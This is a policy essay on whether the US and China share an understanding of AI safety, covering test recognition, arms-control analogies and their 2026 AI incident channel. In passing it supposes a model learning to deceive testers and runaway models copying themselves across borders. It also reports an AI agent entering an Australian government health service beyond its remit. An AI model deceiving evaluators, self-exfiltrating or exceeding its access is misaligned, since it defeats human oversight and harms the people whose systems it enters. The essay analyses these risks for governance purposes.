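Mutual recognition would be stronger evidence. A Chinese regulator would accept an American laboratory's test in place of its own, and an American regulator would do the same with a Chinese test. At the first meeting of TC260's AI safety group in March 2026, Zhou Bowen suggested exploring international recognition of test results, AI Safety in China reports. That July, CAICT launched an international initiative to pool tests and benchmarks, according to Tanner and colleagues. Joining such an initiative requires little commitment, whereas a regulator that relies on another country's test accepts the blame if the test misses something.

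CAICT publishes its results without naming the models, and it would have to name them before a foreign regulator could rely on the results. Political distrust is a bigger problem. An American official who accepted a Chinese certificate for a Chinese model would have to defend that decision in Congress, and Chinese officials who accepted American tests would face similar suspicion. Because distrust alone could keep the two sides from recognizing each other's results, a failure to do so would be weak evidence that they understand safety differently. If they did recognize each other's results, that would be strong evidence that they agree on the tests covered.

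### What would remain undecided

A good survey would show what engineers think, but engineers don't usually decide whether to release a model. The views of Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, could matter more to the company's conduct than those of 150 engineers across the industry, and no sampling method can guarantee that he will answer. Documents and budgets would help show what executives think, but they are the hardest evidence to get.

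The results would also go out of date quickly. Grace and colleagues found that researchers' forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A study that took two years to negotiate and run might describe opinions that both groups no longer held. Repeating a short version every six months would be more useful than running one very large survey.

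Even clear results wouldn't determine how much agreement counts as a shared understanding. If Chinese and American engineers agreed about ten of the twelve incidents and disagreed about the two political ones, Singer could reasonably say that they share an understanding of AI safety. Colville could reply that Chinese law puts the political incidents first.

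## Can the two sides cooperate without a shared understanding?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, although nobody has established whether the two countries' developers mean the same thing by safety. How well the channel can work depends partly on how much shared understanding it requires.

The two sides might share a goal. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, quotes Geoffrey Hinton comparing the situation to the 1950s, when Washington and Moscow could cooperate because neither wanted a global nuclear war. Hinton argues that no country today wants AI to take over.

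The two sides might cooperate simply because their interests overlap, even if their purposes differ. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials favor safety talks because Washington would gain insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can hardly share that purpose, but it can have its own reasons to attend.

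Or they might share a theory, meaning they explain the danger in the same way. Two governments with the same theory of loss of control might both expect a model to learn to deceive its testers if its training rewarded high scores.

### One rule, several reasons

A rule could require a government that learns of a runaway model from its own country to warn the other government at once. People can accept a rule like this for different reasons, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). In his example, people who value nature for itself and people who hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine can agree to protect endangered species without settling which reason is right.

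American and Chinese officials could accept the warning rule for different reasons, without either side having to persuade the other. The Americans could accept it because they fear a cyberattack that nobody ordered, and the Chinese because a model outside human control is also outside the Party's control.

The reasons matter when an unexpected case comes up. Suppose a runaway American model only posts essays against the Communist Party on Chinese websites. An official who supports the rule to protect the Party would expect a warning, while one who supports it to prevent cyberattacks might see nothing to report.

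Sunstein also noticed the opposite pattern, in which people agree on a general principle but not on the cases it covers. Nearly all Americans support free speech, for example, but disagree about whether it protects hate speech. A promise to report AI "incidents" without defining the word is this kind of agreement.

The philosopher John Rawls developed a more demanding idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions or philosophies all support the same political principles, each on moral grounds drawn from their own beliefs. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each party keeps only while it serves that party's interests. His example was a treaty between two rival states.

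For the warning rule, the difference would show when a warning became embarrassing. Let *p* be the chance that the other government mistakes the incident for a deliberate attack, *L* the loss that would follow, and *c* the cost of admitting the problem. If a warning would prevent the mistake, a purely selfish government sends it when

*p* × *L* > *c*

In an example with invented figures, if a mistake has a 5% chance of happening and would do 1,000 units of harm, a warning is worth 50 units. The government warns if the admission would do it 20 units of harm and stays silent if it would do 80. A government in an overlapping consensus would warn in both cases, because it would think it wrong to leave the other country's people exposed.

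Rawls was writing about citizens of one democracy, so his idea doesn't apply neatly to two rival governments. The public evidence about Washington and Beijing fits a modus vivendi better. A modus vivendi may be enough to support a warning rule, provided that staying silent usually hurts a government more than being candid.

The best-known paper to apply this kind of reasoning to AI across cultures is *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu. It compares Europe and North America with East Asia and argues that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding damages trust relative to real disagreement. One of its examples is Western writing about China's social credit system.

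Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued that countries can cooperate despite real disagreements, because they don't have to agree on standards for every use of AI and can sometimes agree on a practical measure while disagreeing about the values behind it. To reduce misunderstanding, they recommended translating key documents, publishing in several languages and exchanging researchers.

The paper supports its argument with examples but doesn't measure how much distrust comes from misunderstanding. Some of the distrust in 2026 clearly has other causes. For example, Chinese officials understand American chip controls very well and still object to them.

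### What nuclear arms control can show

The United States and the Soviet Union reached several agreements on nuclear weapons while disagreeing about almost everything else. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler credits these agreements largely to a small group of American strategists and scientists. Around 1960 they developed a theory of arms control that implied missile defenses could be dangerous. A country that expected to survive retaliation might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through the defenses.

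In Adler's account, American officials accepted these ideas first, and Soviet experts then picked them up through scientific meetings and official contacts. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American case against missile defenses. But five years later Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites.

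Skeptics reply that the Soviet Union accepted arms limits out of self-interest. Missile defenses were expensive and unreliable, and the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so it had less to fear from a freeze. The US Senate had also narrowly backed an American defense system in 1969, which gave Moscow a reason to stop a race it might lose. Soviet generals went on planning to fight and win a nuclear war, which suggests that they had not adopted the whole American theory.

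Both things changed between 1967 and 1972, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be. Interests explain why Moscow wanted a deal better than they explain why the deal limited defenses, which most people would consider the harmless half of an arsenal. Limits on defenses look strange without the theory behind them, so an agreement like this probably does need some shared theory.

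A duty to warn makes intuitive sense, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted one before they limited their missile defenses. In September 1971, they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Officials on both sides would have recognized such an incident, whatever they thought about deterrence. Trouble with an AI system has no equally obvious sign. A runaway model could look like ordinary hacking for days, and a government might not know that it had something to report.

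The academics' dialogues on AI safety resemble the scientific meetings in Adler's account, but companies own the leading AI models, whereas governments owned the missiles. Governments could also count many of each other's missiles using satellites, which cannot show what an AI model has learned to do.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to 陈, they discussed AI's risks and global governance. Their summaries already differed, since the American side had complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese side about American restrictions on technology.

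In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government can support this statement without any view on what AI safety means, because it covers one clearly defined decision. The two governments do not seem to have held a second round of the Geneva talks before the subject came up again in 2026.

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that China announced an AI dialogue afterward and that the United States had issued no similar statement when the analysis came out. Asked which guardrails he had discussed with Xi, Trump said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web.

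Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the next talks in New York on September 20, mainly to discuss trade, AI and critical minerals (*US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

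Xi's visit to Washington later that week produced the agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese television that he understood the AI channel was already running. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public about who would staff it or what should happen after an alert.

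Both governments expected another exchange in November. On November 10, Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It is unclear whether that counted as the November round. The governments had announced no separate date by November 17. A week later, Gilad Abiri (2026), in an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session since.

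The main reported result concerns military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which is a narrower promise. It is also unclear what "involved" requires, since a commander who launches a drone and lets it choose its own targets has been involved in some sense.

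BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. No list of the guardrails has been published. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump used the occasion to oppose global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

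### Two texts for one agreement

The governments published separate accounts of the September agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
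| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese government continued to say "AI".

The two governments' names for the subject of their channel probably refer to the same thing. A few days after the summit, Trump ordered the US government to adopt "superintelligence" as its term for AI in general. Researchers normally use the word for AI far beyond human ability, and if American officials meant it that way, their channel would exclude nearly every incident so far. The difference in names mostly shows that two governments can join one arrangement without agreeing on what to call its subject.

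The differences in emphasis may matter more. Bessent expected to discuss testing before release and human authority over important decisions, and EconoTimes notes that China's public summary listed neither. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Washington meeting, Xi spoke of jointly preventing the misuse of AI and keeping it under human control. Those goals overlap with Bessent's list, but they are general enough to apply equally well to deepfakes.

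### What would each side report?

Chinese officials know that the definitions are missing. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* is a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. It cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short and that the details would wait until November. The commentary asks which events count as major risks and which model behaviors count as serious loss of control. It also asks how quickly a government must report, what it must share and what happens if it doesn't.

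The table lists answers the two governments might give in six hypothetical cases. The answers are inferred from official documents and statements, and no official has confirmed them.

| Case | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself from one country's servers to the other's | An incident | An incident |
| An American agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test | An incident | An incident, or possibly an attack |
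| A fake video shows a president ordering a missile strike | An incident | An incident |
| Criminals use a downloaded Chinese model to rob an American bank | Probably an incident | Perhaps a crime for the police |
| An American chatbot tells Chinese users that the Party has no right to rule | Lawful speech | A threat to political security |
| The United States cuts off a Chinese laboratory's chips | Trade policy | A listed AI safety risk, though hardly an incident |

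The governments would probably agree about the first three. The second is still dangerous, because Chinese investigators would see an American program inside a hospital's computers before they knew why it was there. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical accident as an attack.

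The bank robbery is harder to classify. The Chinese term for loss of control can also cover misuse, so Beijing could count a serious crime as an AI incident. But it would also have a reason not to, because each report would strengthen the case Bessent was making after Shenzhen, when he cited "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks as a reason for America to keep its lead.

Political content could enter the channel, since neither published text rules it out. The Chinese commentary includes deepfakes that damage social trust in its list of harms that AI could do to the public. If Beijing reported a chatbot's answer about Taiwan, American officials could not lawfully order the company to change the answer. They might also start to treat messages on the channel as propaganda, which would be a serious problem when a real warning arrived. The fake video of a missile order is different because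 it could start a war whether or not anyone considers it political speech.

It is also unclear who would have to report. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the 1986 Chernobyl disaster until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Governments afterwards adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which requires the country where an accident happens to report it if the radiation could affect another country. The United States and China have both joined the convention.

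An AI incident may be spread across several countries. A Chinese company could publish a model's weights, a user in Brazil could run them on a rented American server, and the model could attack a bank in Singapore. The developer might learn of the attack from the news.

Even when a model runs on its developer's own servers, the affected government may learn of an incident late. An OpenAI agent got into parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026. OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on September 10, 陈 reports. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and the warning still took nearly three months. An incident channel between governments would not have helped for the first two, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed the problem.

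Cooperation depends as much on willingness to talk as on shared definitions. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defense secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. Beijing declined, even though both sides knew what the incident was. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency, which seems sensible given that record.

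### Is it better to leave the words vague?

Vague wording helped the negotiators reach an agreement in September. They had little time, and defining "incident" would have immediately raised the questions about political content and chips. Leaving the word undefined also lets each government present the deal in its own terms. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, could insist that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", while the Chinese commentary could ask for more countries to have a voice.

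Definitions may also be easier to write once there are cases to look at. The same commentary argues that without reports, nobody can build the record of incidents needed to learn how the risks develop. On this view, the governments should start exchanging reports and let a shared understanding develop from them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested that they start modestly, by exchanging technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

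Diplomats have long relied on such vagueness. In 1972 the United States "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, without endorsing it, and the two countries were able to resume contact after two decades of hostility. But in the 1979 agreement that established full relations, the Chinese text used a word for "acknowledges" that usually means "recognizes" (承认), and the two governments still disagree about what the United States accepted.

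Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, sees the same thing in the May 2026 summit and calls it "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability". In Washington the phrase often means lowering the risk of conflict between rivals, while in Beijing it also means respecting China's "core interests", including Taiwan. An American measure could therefore be consistent with Washington's reading of the agreement but violate Beijing's. For example, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

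Putting off definitions can lead to disputes later, as it did in arms control. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but they could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The Americans announced their own definition, but the Soviets never accepted it and went on to deploy the SS-19, a missile much larger than the one it replaced. American critics called this cheating, although the Soviets had never agreed to a definition that ruled it out, and the dispute made later treaties harder to defend in the Senate.

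The missile dispute lasted for years, and nobody had to settle it quickly. But an argument about whether something is an AI incident could start during the incident, while each side was wondering whether the other was attacking it.

The governments can leave their reasons for the warning rule unstated indefinitely, because a warning is useful whatever the motive behind it. But they need to define what triggers a warning soon, because the official on duty has to know when to call. A short list of events that both must report would probably be enough to start with, such as a model that copies itself across the border or an agent that breaks into the other country's hospitals or power grid. Either side could still report other events, and neither would have to say whether a chatbot's opinion of the Chinese Communist Party is a safety problem.
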